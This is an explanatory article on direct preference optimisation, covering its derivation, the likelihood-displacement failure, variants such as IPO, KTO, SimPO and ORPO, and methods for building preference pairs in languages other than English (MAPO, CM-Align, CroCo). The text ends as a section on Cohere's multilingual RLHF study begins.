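# Direct preference optimisation for multilingual models, user intent and image diffusion models

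## How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a generative model on comparisons between possible outputs. A person, or another model, looks at two outputs for the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then raises the probability of that output relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. In RLHF, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores. DPO replaces these steps with a single loss function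 that takes about four lines of code, so it needs no separate reward model and the language model doesn't have to generate answers during training.

The method began with language models, and most of the testing has been in English. Researchers have since applied it to multilingual models, to answering requests according to what the user meant, and to image generators.

### From a comparison to a loss

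A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so people work with their logarithms. For example, an answer with a log probability of −52 has probability e⁻⁵². The symbol x stands for the prompt, y_w for the chosen output (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). The two labelled outputs form a preference pair.

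To learn from pairs one needs some account of where the labels come from. DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Each output has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and the chance that a judge prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

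A response has a 50% chance of being preferred over another when their scores are equal, 73% when its score is 1 higher, and 95% when its score is 3 higher. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation relies on this.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that RLHF already had, which is to find the model π that earns a high reward without straying far from where it began:

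$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the outputs that π writes for prompts from the dataset D. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate good answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π is from π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over outputs that π writes, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Without that penalty, the model could drift to strange outputs for which the reward scores mean little, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

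This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, both terms fit under one average, and a little algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

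Only the KL term on the right depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. So the best model is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then divided by the partition function Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.4 multiplies one output's odds against another by e⁴, about 55. With β = 1, the same advantage multiplies them by about 1.5.

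Earlier work already contained this solution, but it was hard to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: β times the log ratio of the output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The second is the troublesome sum, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels. Put the model in training, π_θ (θ stands for its adjustable parameters), in the place of π*, ask for the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable, and the result is the DPO loss.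 For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l\big)$$

where ρ_w and ρ_l are the log ratios of the chosen and the rejected output:

$$\rho_w = \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x), \qquad \rho_l = \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs in the dataset.

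The quantity inside σ is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. Computing it takes four log probabilities, one for each output under each of the two models. The substitution loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of this log-ratio form, and the two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

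The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, shows what a single step does. For one pair with margin m it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen output up and that of the rejected output down. The weight on each step, σ(−m), is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin m grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate.

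DPO gave good results in its first tests, which used small models. Researchers used it to train a model of 6 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. When human raters compared DPO and PPO summaries directly, they preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time.

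### How the chosen output can lose probability

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen output in a pair a log probability of −52 and the rejected one −58. Here are two states that training might reach.

| | Before training | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, chosen | −52 | −50 | −53 |
| Log probability, rejected | −58 | −60 | −63 |
| Log ratio, chosen | 0 | 2 | −1 |
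| Log ratio, rejected | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Gradient weight | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Case A is the desired result. The chosen output has gained 2 in log probability and the rejected one has lost 2, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4, the loss is −log σ(0.4) ≈ 0.513, and the weight on the next step is σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40. In case B the chosen output has lost 1 and the rejected one has lost 5, so the margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 5) = 0.4. The loss and the weight are the same as in case A because they depend only on the difference between the two log ratios, even though the chosen output is now only 37% as probable as it was at the start.

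In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term "likelihood displacement" for this failure, in which the margin grows while the chosen output becomes less likely. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the pair loses goes to other outputs. This is benign if those outputs are paraphrases of the chosen answer, but they can also have the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trained three small models on a single prompt whose two answers were one token each. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

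Their explanation is geometric. A language model stores a vector for each token, and the score it gives a token is the inner product of that vector with its internal state. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction. What is left after taking "Never" away from "No" need not contain much negation, and it may point towards tokens of the opposite meaning. For longer answers the team derived a similarity score,

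$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal states along the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the further the chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring subsets they rose. Edit distance, a plain count of how much the wording differs, did not predict the effect.

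The result people usually cite comes from a more realistic experiment. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and trained with DPO. The refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant to make the model refuse. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on held-out test data, where the likelihoods of chosen and rejected answers both fall. Much of this must be harmless, given how often DPO improves a model's general instruction-following. But a rising margin between chosen and rejected answers during training is not evidence that the model has become more likely to give the answers people preferred.

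The common remedy adds the log-likelihood of the chosen output to the loss, which amounts to some supervised fine-tuning alongside the comparison:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

In the worked example, the DPO gradient pushes the chosen output up and the rejected output down with the same coefficient, 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the extra term raises the upward coefficient to 0.14 and leaves the downward one at 0.04. Case B now also has a higher loss than case A. In the refusal experiment, the extra term stopped the collapse, but discarding all but the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates more.

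### Four variants

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss, and four of them recur in work on multilingual models, user intent and image diffusion models. In the formulas, ρ_w and ρ_l are again the log ratios of the chosen and rejected outputs, and ρ without a subscript is the log ratio of a single output.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the gap between the log ratios a fixed target, with τ in the role of β:

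$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO to prevent overfitting. The DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. If one output wins every recorded comparison, as happens whenever a dataset compares a pair just once, the DPO optimum gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Under IPO with τ = 0.1, training stops widening the gap once it reaches 5. However, cases A and B both have a gap of 4, so IPO does not distinguish between them. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO.

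Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which takes its name from the psychologists behind prospect theory, needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, score each output against a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model overall:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big] & \text{if the output is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho))\big] & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

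A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is enough to train on. The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for having more of one label than the other.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and uses the average log probability per token, where |y| is the length of an output and γ a margin that the chosen output must exceed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

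*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) aims to fix a mismatch between DPO training and text generation. DPO trains the ratio of the model's probabilities to those of a reference model, but the trained model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng, Xia and Chen found that, after DPO training, the chosen answer had a higher average log probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

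Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) folds the comparison into supervised fine-tuning, with no reference model and no separate first stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

Here L_SFT is the usual loss for imitating the chosen output, and P(y) is the geometric mean of the output's token probabilities. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) noticed that fine-tuning on chosen outputs alone also raises the probability of rejected ones, so they added the second term as a mild penalty.

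Each of these methods tends to score best in the paper that introduced it. In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues ran all of them on Mistral-7B and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers. SimPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5%, against 15.1% for DPO, 14.7% for ORPO, 13.1% for KTO and 11.8% for IPO. In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues started from another Mistral-based model and measured 53.5% for KTO on a set of school mathematics problems, 40.0% for DPO and 36.5% for ORPO. Nathan Lambert concludes in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, which would explain the conflicting rankings.

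### Where the pairs come from

Two distinctions about data recur throughout the literature, and people often confuse them. The first is between offline training, which uses a fixed set of preference pairs, and online training, which samples and scores new outputs as it proceeds, as PPO does. The second is between on-policy data, which comes from the model being trained, and off-policy data, which comes from another model.

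The original form of DPO is offline, but its pairs can start out on-policy. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model writes both answers, and it is identical to the model being trained at the first step. As training changes the model, the fixed pairs gradually become off-policy. Meng and colleagues built one of their datasets similarly. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, a small reward model scored them, and the best and worst became the pair. Developers can also compromise between offline and online training by training for a while, sampling new pairs from the updated model and training again.

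Off-policy pairs are common because developers can simply download a public dataset. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes that smaller models often learn from pairs that larger proprietary systems wrote. How much this harms the trained model is unsettled. Lambert reports that including some on-policy answers helps, since the model then trains on wordings it would actually produce. He also points to later work in which the gap in quality within a pair mattered more than the source of the answers, for example when the chosen answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. On-policy sampling can also work poorly because two samples from the same model are often nearly the same answer, as the refusal experiment showed.

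### DPO in the models of 2025 and 2026

DPO is now a routine stage in open training recipes, usually in the middle. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes current post-training as combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with DPO typically following the fine-tuning. Lambert lists several examples from 2025. The open model Olmo 3 used DPO on written-out reasoning, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 mixed it with a second offline loss, and Liquid AI's LFM2 applied a length-normalised form before a last round of reinforcement learning. He concludes that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use methods that could produce better results.

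DPO is appealing partly because it takes little compute. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI shapes the models that learn from it, each DPO run took five hours on six graphics processors, with settings borrowed from Olmo 3. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) gives an unusually clear comparison of results with and without the DPO stage, using agents that write formally checkable reasoning. Its fine-tuned and DPO-trained models, each with 4 billion parameters, solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO-trained model also solved 25 that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed 8 that the fine-tuned model solved. DPO more clearly improved how consistently the model solved problems it could already solve.

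### What changes outside English text

The derivation of direct preference optimisation does not assume English, but the quality of the preference pairs limits how well the method works. For most of the world's languages, there are few fluent outputs to compare and few reliable human or automatic judges.

User intent is difficult for DPO because every probability in its formula depends on the prompt x, and a prompt seldom contains everything the person wants. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B because they read the same request in two ways. With β = 0.1, the DPO optimum multiplies the odds of A against B by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model favoured B by 6 in log probability, as in the worked example, B starts about 400 times as likely as A and is still about seven times as likely after training. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove in general that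 DPO can leave the minority's answer more likely. The more fundamental problem is that A may be right for some users and B for others. A model can learn which answer suits which users only if x includes something that distinguishes them, such as an earlier turn of the conversation, a profile or the answer to a clarifying question.

The loss takes four log probabilities, but a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise over many steps, has no practical way to compute the probability of a finished image. Researchers instead use an estimate based on the denoising error, the squared difference between the noise added to an image and the noise the model predicts.

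## Getting preference pairs in languages that have few

English has plenty of preference pairs. UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by AI models, has about 60,000 comparisons. Few other languages have anything similar, so most researchers rely on English data. Some translate the English pairs. Others have a model write answers in the target language, then rank them using the model's English answers or a scorer trained on English. Researchers can also pay speakers of the language to compare answers, but this is expensive.

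### Translating English pairs

The simplest approach is to translate the prompt and both answers and keep the English label. The 2023 dataset Okapi consists of English training data translated into other languages. It has 42,000 comparisons per language, according to *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026), which trains on them. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) also uses translation to build data for its 23-language study. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs that a GPT-5 model translated into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali.

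Translating existing preference pairs costs little and works for any language with a decent translation system. However, the pairs are off-policy, and a translation mistake can change which answer is better. Even a correct translation differs from what people write in the language, and linguists call these differences translationese.

In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for each language to tell human translations from original writing. The classifiers rely on surface features, such as how often common words appear. In German, for example, original texts use *auch* ("also") more often than translations do, and *äußerst* ("extremely") less often. When Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B translated English speeches into German, the German classifier labelled every text as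 a translation. On a cleaner dataset, limited to confirmed native speakers, it identified 76% of Gemini's translations and 61% of Llama's.

Having a model write directly in the language reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The classifier still labelled 60% of Gemini's German texts and 38% of Llama's as translations. Human readers noticed less. A native German speaker flagged none of Gemini's sentences, and a native Spanish speaker flagged 29%. These readers were on the research team and saw only 60 sentences per language, so the comparison is rough.

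The effect of these traces of translation on DPO depends on which answers in the pair carry them. A training step pushes the probabilities of the two answers in opposite directions, so its effects on features they share largely cancel. Training therefore does little to encourage a translated style when both answers are translations, but when only the chosen answers are, the model can reduce its loss by adopting that style.

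### Using the model's own English answers

In *MAPO*, She, Zou and colleagues (2024) use English only to produce the preference labels. Their model answers a maths problem several times in, for example, Bengali, and once in English. A small translation model then computes how probable the English answer is as a translation of each Bengali one. They assume that a higher probability means a better Bengali answer, because models usually reason best in English. Ranking the Bengali answers this way gives many preference pairs per problem without requiring the correct solution.

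After three rounds of sampling and DPO, a 7-billion-parameter maths model improved from 41.2% to 57.4% on MSVAMP, a set of word problems in ten languages. Its score in Bengali rose from 27.7% to 48.8%. The gain was much smaller on MGSM, a harder set, where the average rose from 39.5% to 41.6% and the English score fell from 52.0% to 45.6%. The choice of problems mattered far more than the choice of translation model, which made little difference. When She and colleagues built pairs from problems that the model had already seen in supervised fine-tuning, its MSVAMP score fell to 31.6%, because the model had nearly memorised the solutions and its sampled answers were too alike to make useful pairs.

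MAPO's score measures whether two texts mean the same thing, which suits maths better than open-ended requests, where two good answers can have little in common. It also passes on any mistake in the English answer.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, dispensed with scoring altogether. They assume that the model's English answer is better than its answer in another language, and that it remains better after translation. The model writes both answers and does the translating itself:

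| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| In English | The English answer | The Spanish answer, translated into English |
| In Spanish | The English answer, translated into Spanish | The Spanish answer |

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs from 1,000 prompts, using DPO plus the log-likelihood term that guards against likelihood displacement, then repeated the process with the updated model. Its average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo over five languages rose from 14.7% to 22.2%. English improved too, from 24.9% to 34.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the translated answers alone reached an average of only 18.3% and made English worse, so the rejected answers contributed to the improvement.

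The labels are noisy, though. GPT-4's judgments matched them for 57% of Spanish pairs and 79% of Japanese pairs, in samples of 100 per language. The Japanese figure is high partly because the original model often answered Japanese prompts in the wrong language. After one round of training on pairs that included no Japanese, the model made this mistake less often, and the accuracy of the Japanese labels dropped sharply. The method therefore helps most where the model is weakest, and helps less with each round. It also has the flaw described above, because for every non-English prompt the chosen answer is a translation and the rejected one is not.

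### Scoring with an English-aligned model

A model that has been through DPO contains a scorer, the implicit reward. In a follow-up, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, took a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO on English pairs and used its implicit reward to label answers in other languages. For a prompt x and an answer y, the score is

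$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid G(x))}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid G(x))} - \alpha|y|$$

Here G(x) is the English version of the prompt, preceded by an instruction to answer only in the target language. The answer stays in that language. The last term penalises length, with α set so that chosen and rejected answers are about equally long. The model writes ten answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form the pair.

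Two variants show how much the English prompt matters. One scores the answer against the prompt in its original language. The other translates the answer into English first. The team also tried an ordinary reward model trained on multilingual conversations. They then checked how often GPT-4o agreed with the labels, on 100 pairs per language:

| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average |
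|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Native-language prompt, original answer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| English prompt, translated answer | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The averages include English, where the three implicit rewards are identical. Without English, they are about 0.65 for English prompts, 0.56 for native-language prompts and 0.47 for translated answers, and the ordinary reward model gets 0.62. With 400 non-English pairs, each of these averages has a standard error of about 0.025. The advantage of English prompts over native-language ones is probably real, but their advantage over the ordinary reward model may not be. Scoring translated answers is no better than chance. All these figures measure agreement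 with GPT-4o, which is itself an automatic judge.

After two rounds of training on 3,000 prompts, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers, rose from 12.3% to 18.2%, so about half of the gain came with longer answers. In a separate run on lower-resource languages, the ordinary win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. Yang and colleagues also ran their earlier method on the same starting model, and it reached 17.0%.

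The method requires a model already trained with DPO in English and the reference model from that training, which developers don't always release. It doesn't require translated answers or new labels.

### Selecting pairs by consistency

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CM-Align*, also compared answers with an English one but chose that English answer more carefully. The model writes 30 English answers to each prompt, and the one that agrees most with the others becomes the reference. In another language, the answer most consistent with the reference becomes the chosen answer and the least consistent becomes the rejected one. Consistency means the same final number for maths, similar programs for code, and similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) for general requests. The researchers discard a maths or code prompt if all the answers agree.

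With voting, the reference was correct on 91% of maths problems for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 81% for an English answer picked at random. Using the random answers as references lowered the trained model's MGSM score from 65.1% to 62.0%. Measuring consistency by embedding similarity instead of the final number lowered the score more, to 57.8%, slightly below the 58.8% the model started with.

The team also trained the same models with the earlier methods. These are the averages over all tested languages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

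| Pairs | Maths, % correct | Code, % correct | General requests, win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.9 | 38.9 | 44.1 |
| Random selection | 56.8 | 32.3 | 46.9 |
| MAPO | 60.2 | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| Language imbalance driven rewarding | 54.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| CM-Align | 61.2 | 53.3 | 55.3 |

CM-Align leads MAPO in maths by one percentage point here, which could be chance on a test of 2,500 questions. The lead was five points on Llama-3.2-3B. MAPO does surprisingly well on code and general requests, given that its score seems poorly suited to them.

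Zhang and colleagues also report that 79% to 92% of CM-Align's maths pairs had a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one, compared with 7% to 17% of MAPO's. Pairs of two correct or two incorrect answers also fail this test, so MAPO's low figures don't mean that most of its labels are backwards. CM-Align avoids some such pairs by filtering out prompts whose answers all agree.

Language imbalance driven rewarding looks much worse here than in its own paper, which also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This may be partly due to how each team measured the starting model. In the original paper, the model's Spanish score on MGSM rose from 45.6% to 64.0%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 63.6% before training and 65.6% after. Much of the original gain may have come from fixing weaknesses that appear only under particular prompts or scoring rules.

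### CroCo

All of these methods use the model's English ability to decide which answer is better. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) asked whether a reward model trained on English comparisons could score answers in other languages. They machine-translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The model in training wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and an off-the-shelf reward model scored them. The reward model's preference training was all in English, but it started from Qwen3-8B, a multilingual model.

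The chosen answer is the one with the highest score. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to μ − 2σ, where μ is the mean of the scores for that prompt and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose a prompt has 20 answers with these scores:

| Score | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The mean is 10. The squared differences from the mean add up to 80, so the variance is 80/20 = 4 and σ is 2. The target is 10 − 2 × 2 = 6. The answer scoring 13 is chosen, the one scoring 6 is rejected, and the one scoring 4 goes unused. Earlier work in English found that rejecting an answer near this point was better than rejecting the very worst. With 64 scores on a bell curve, only one or two fall below μ − 2σ, so the rejected answer is still usually among the worst few. In one example, the rejected answer to a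 prompt about a drain plug was about autonomous vehicles.

The researchers trained EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter aya-3B on seven languages, including English, either one at a time or all together. They tested the models on EuroEval, a collection of reading, knowledge and reasoning tests. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, each with both kinds of training). Its scores changed by between −1.3 and +3.6 points, mostly by about a point or less. Training made almost no difference to aya-3B's scores, none of which moved by more than 0.6 points. The paper's text reports that aya-3B improved in 11 settings, but its results table shows 7.

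Supervised fine-tuning, by comparison, lowered scores substantially. Training on the translated dataset in all languages at once lowered EuroLLM-9B's scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points and aya-3B's by 3.8 to 11.3. Fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring of the 64 answers did less harm to EuroLLM-9B, but aya-3B still lost at least 3 points in every setting. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott say DPO avoided these losses because it uses comparisons. However, the fine-tuning runs used a learning rate 40 times higher than DPO's, which could account for some of the forgetting.

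The results on open-ended requests were better. With a Qwen model as the judge, the multilingual version of EuroLLM-9B had length-controlled win rates of 54% to 58% against the original model, and aya-3B had 56% to 66% against its own original. With a Mistral model as the judge, the trained EuroLLM-9B still won in all seven languages, by smaller margins, but the trained aya-3B lost in Danish and English. EuroLLM-9B also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when the team trained it on each language separately.

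Several further experiments tested which parts of the recipe matter:

- **On-policy answers.** The team trained EuroLLM-9B on answers that aya-3B had written. In the multilingual runs, the average gain over seven languages was 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 for its own answers. The paper attributes the gap to the answers being off-policy, but aya-3B is also a smaller, weaker model, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.
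- **Translated prompts.** Training on pairs in the target language beat training on English pairs in four of six languages (German, French, Italian and Dutch), going by the scores in the table. The caption says five. Most of the advantage comes from Italian, where the difference was 4.3 points. Without Italian, English pairs did slightly better on average.
- **The language of the prompt.** Multilingual training worked best when the prompt was in the same language as the chosen answer. Matching it to the rejected answer instead lowered the French score by 4.7 points. Italian went the other way and gained 7.3, which suggests that the Italian scores, based on very few tests, are unreliable.
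- **Online training.** Sampling and scoring new answers during training gave no clear gain in Danish, while the fixed pairs gave about 0.6 points. The online run used only 16 answers per prompt, and the team did not try other languages.

CroCo's comparison with earlier methods is weak evidence of which method is best. It includes a 13-billion-parameter MAPO model and an 8-billion-parameter model trained with implicit cross-lingual rewards, and both score below EuroLLM-9B in most languages. But they started from different base models, so the gap may have nothing to do with how their developers made the preference pairs.

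All of the languages are European and use the Latin script, and no humans judged the answers. Sampling also takes a lot of compute. The method needs 1.28 million answers per language, and the experiments took about 8,000 GPU hours in total.

### Does a reward model need to understand every language equally well?

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott argue that the reward model only has to rank answers correctly within each language, so its scores don't have to be comparable between, say, Danish and French. This follows from how they build the pairs. Suppose the reward model multiplies every Danish score by a positive number a and adds a constant c. The same answer still scores highest. The target for the rejected answer moves from μ − 2σ to a(μ − 2σ) + c, and every answer's distance from it is multiplied by a, so the same answer is rejected. DPO then uses only the order of the two answers, not their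 scores.

The argument doesn't hold when the two answers in a pair are in different languages, as they can be in CroCo's multilingual training. A reward model that scored Danish answers too high would then choose too many of them. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of automatic evaluators in 23 languages, takes its title from a bias of this kind. The bias was not a serious problem for CroCo, because the average scores in different languages were within about 0.9 points of each other, while scores within a language had a standard deviation of around 6.

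M-RewardBench is the usual test of the claim that English-trained reward models rank answers well in other languages. It consists of English preference pairs translated into 22 other languages, and it measures how often a model picks the better answer. CroCo's reward model was right 88.2% of the time on average, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Its accuracy was between 90% and 91% in German, French, Italian, Dutch and Spanish, which strongly supports the claim for those languages. But the benchmark doesn't include Danish or any of the four smaller languages in CroCo, and according to *Lost in Translation* (2026), none of the languages it does include counts as low-resource.

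Results on harder pairs are less encouraging. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on English preferences between Reddit answers and tested it on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. It was right 62% of the time on average, compared with 66% for a reward model trained directly on the translated pairs, so most of the errors had little to do with the change of language. They closed the gap by also training the model to represent English and target-language texts in similar ways, which requires unlabelled text in the target language but no new preferences.

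CroCo's task is easier than either test in one respect, because its two answers are usually far apart in quality. But picking the highest of 64 scores favours answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model has a weakness in Maltese, the chosen answers will tend to be ones that score too high because of it.

### Asking people who speak the language

Human annotation doesn't depend on a model's English ability or on a scorer trained in English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open dataset of human-labelled pairs covering several task types and languages. CARE, also human-annotated, focuses on regional and cultural knowledge, where the assumption that English answers are better is weakest. In an example from *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026), a model asked about Greek etiquette repeated common misconceptions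 when it answered in English or Chinese, but got the custom right in Arabic.

Guo and colleagues trained three small models with several methods and tested them on CARE. Language imbalance driven rewarding lowered all three scores by 0.6 to 2.1 points. MAPO lowered two and raised one slightly, while ordinary DPO raised two and lowered one. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that English answers are a poor standard for local knowledge. On mGSM-v2, a maths test for which English answers should be a better standard, MAPO improved two of the three models and left the third almost unchanged.

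Human annotation is expensive to extend to more languages because each one needs its own annotators. The automatic methods need only prompts and computing time, so researchers keep using them even where their assumptions are doubtful.

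## Choosing the training languages and the training method

Once developers can make preference pairs, they still need to decide how many languages to train on and whether to use DPO or an online method. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, by John Dang and colleagues at Cohere, was the first large controlled study of both choices. The team started from Aya 23 8B, which had supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages but no preference training, and compared four training sets: 50,000 English prompts; 50,000 prompts split between English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese; and 50,000 or 230,000 prompts split between all 23 languages.

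The DPO pairs came from two of Cohere's own models. Command, which works best in English, answered in English, and a translation system put its answer into the target language. Command R+, a multilingual model, answered in the target language directly. A reward model then picked the better answer.

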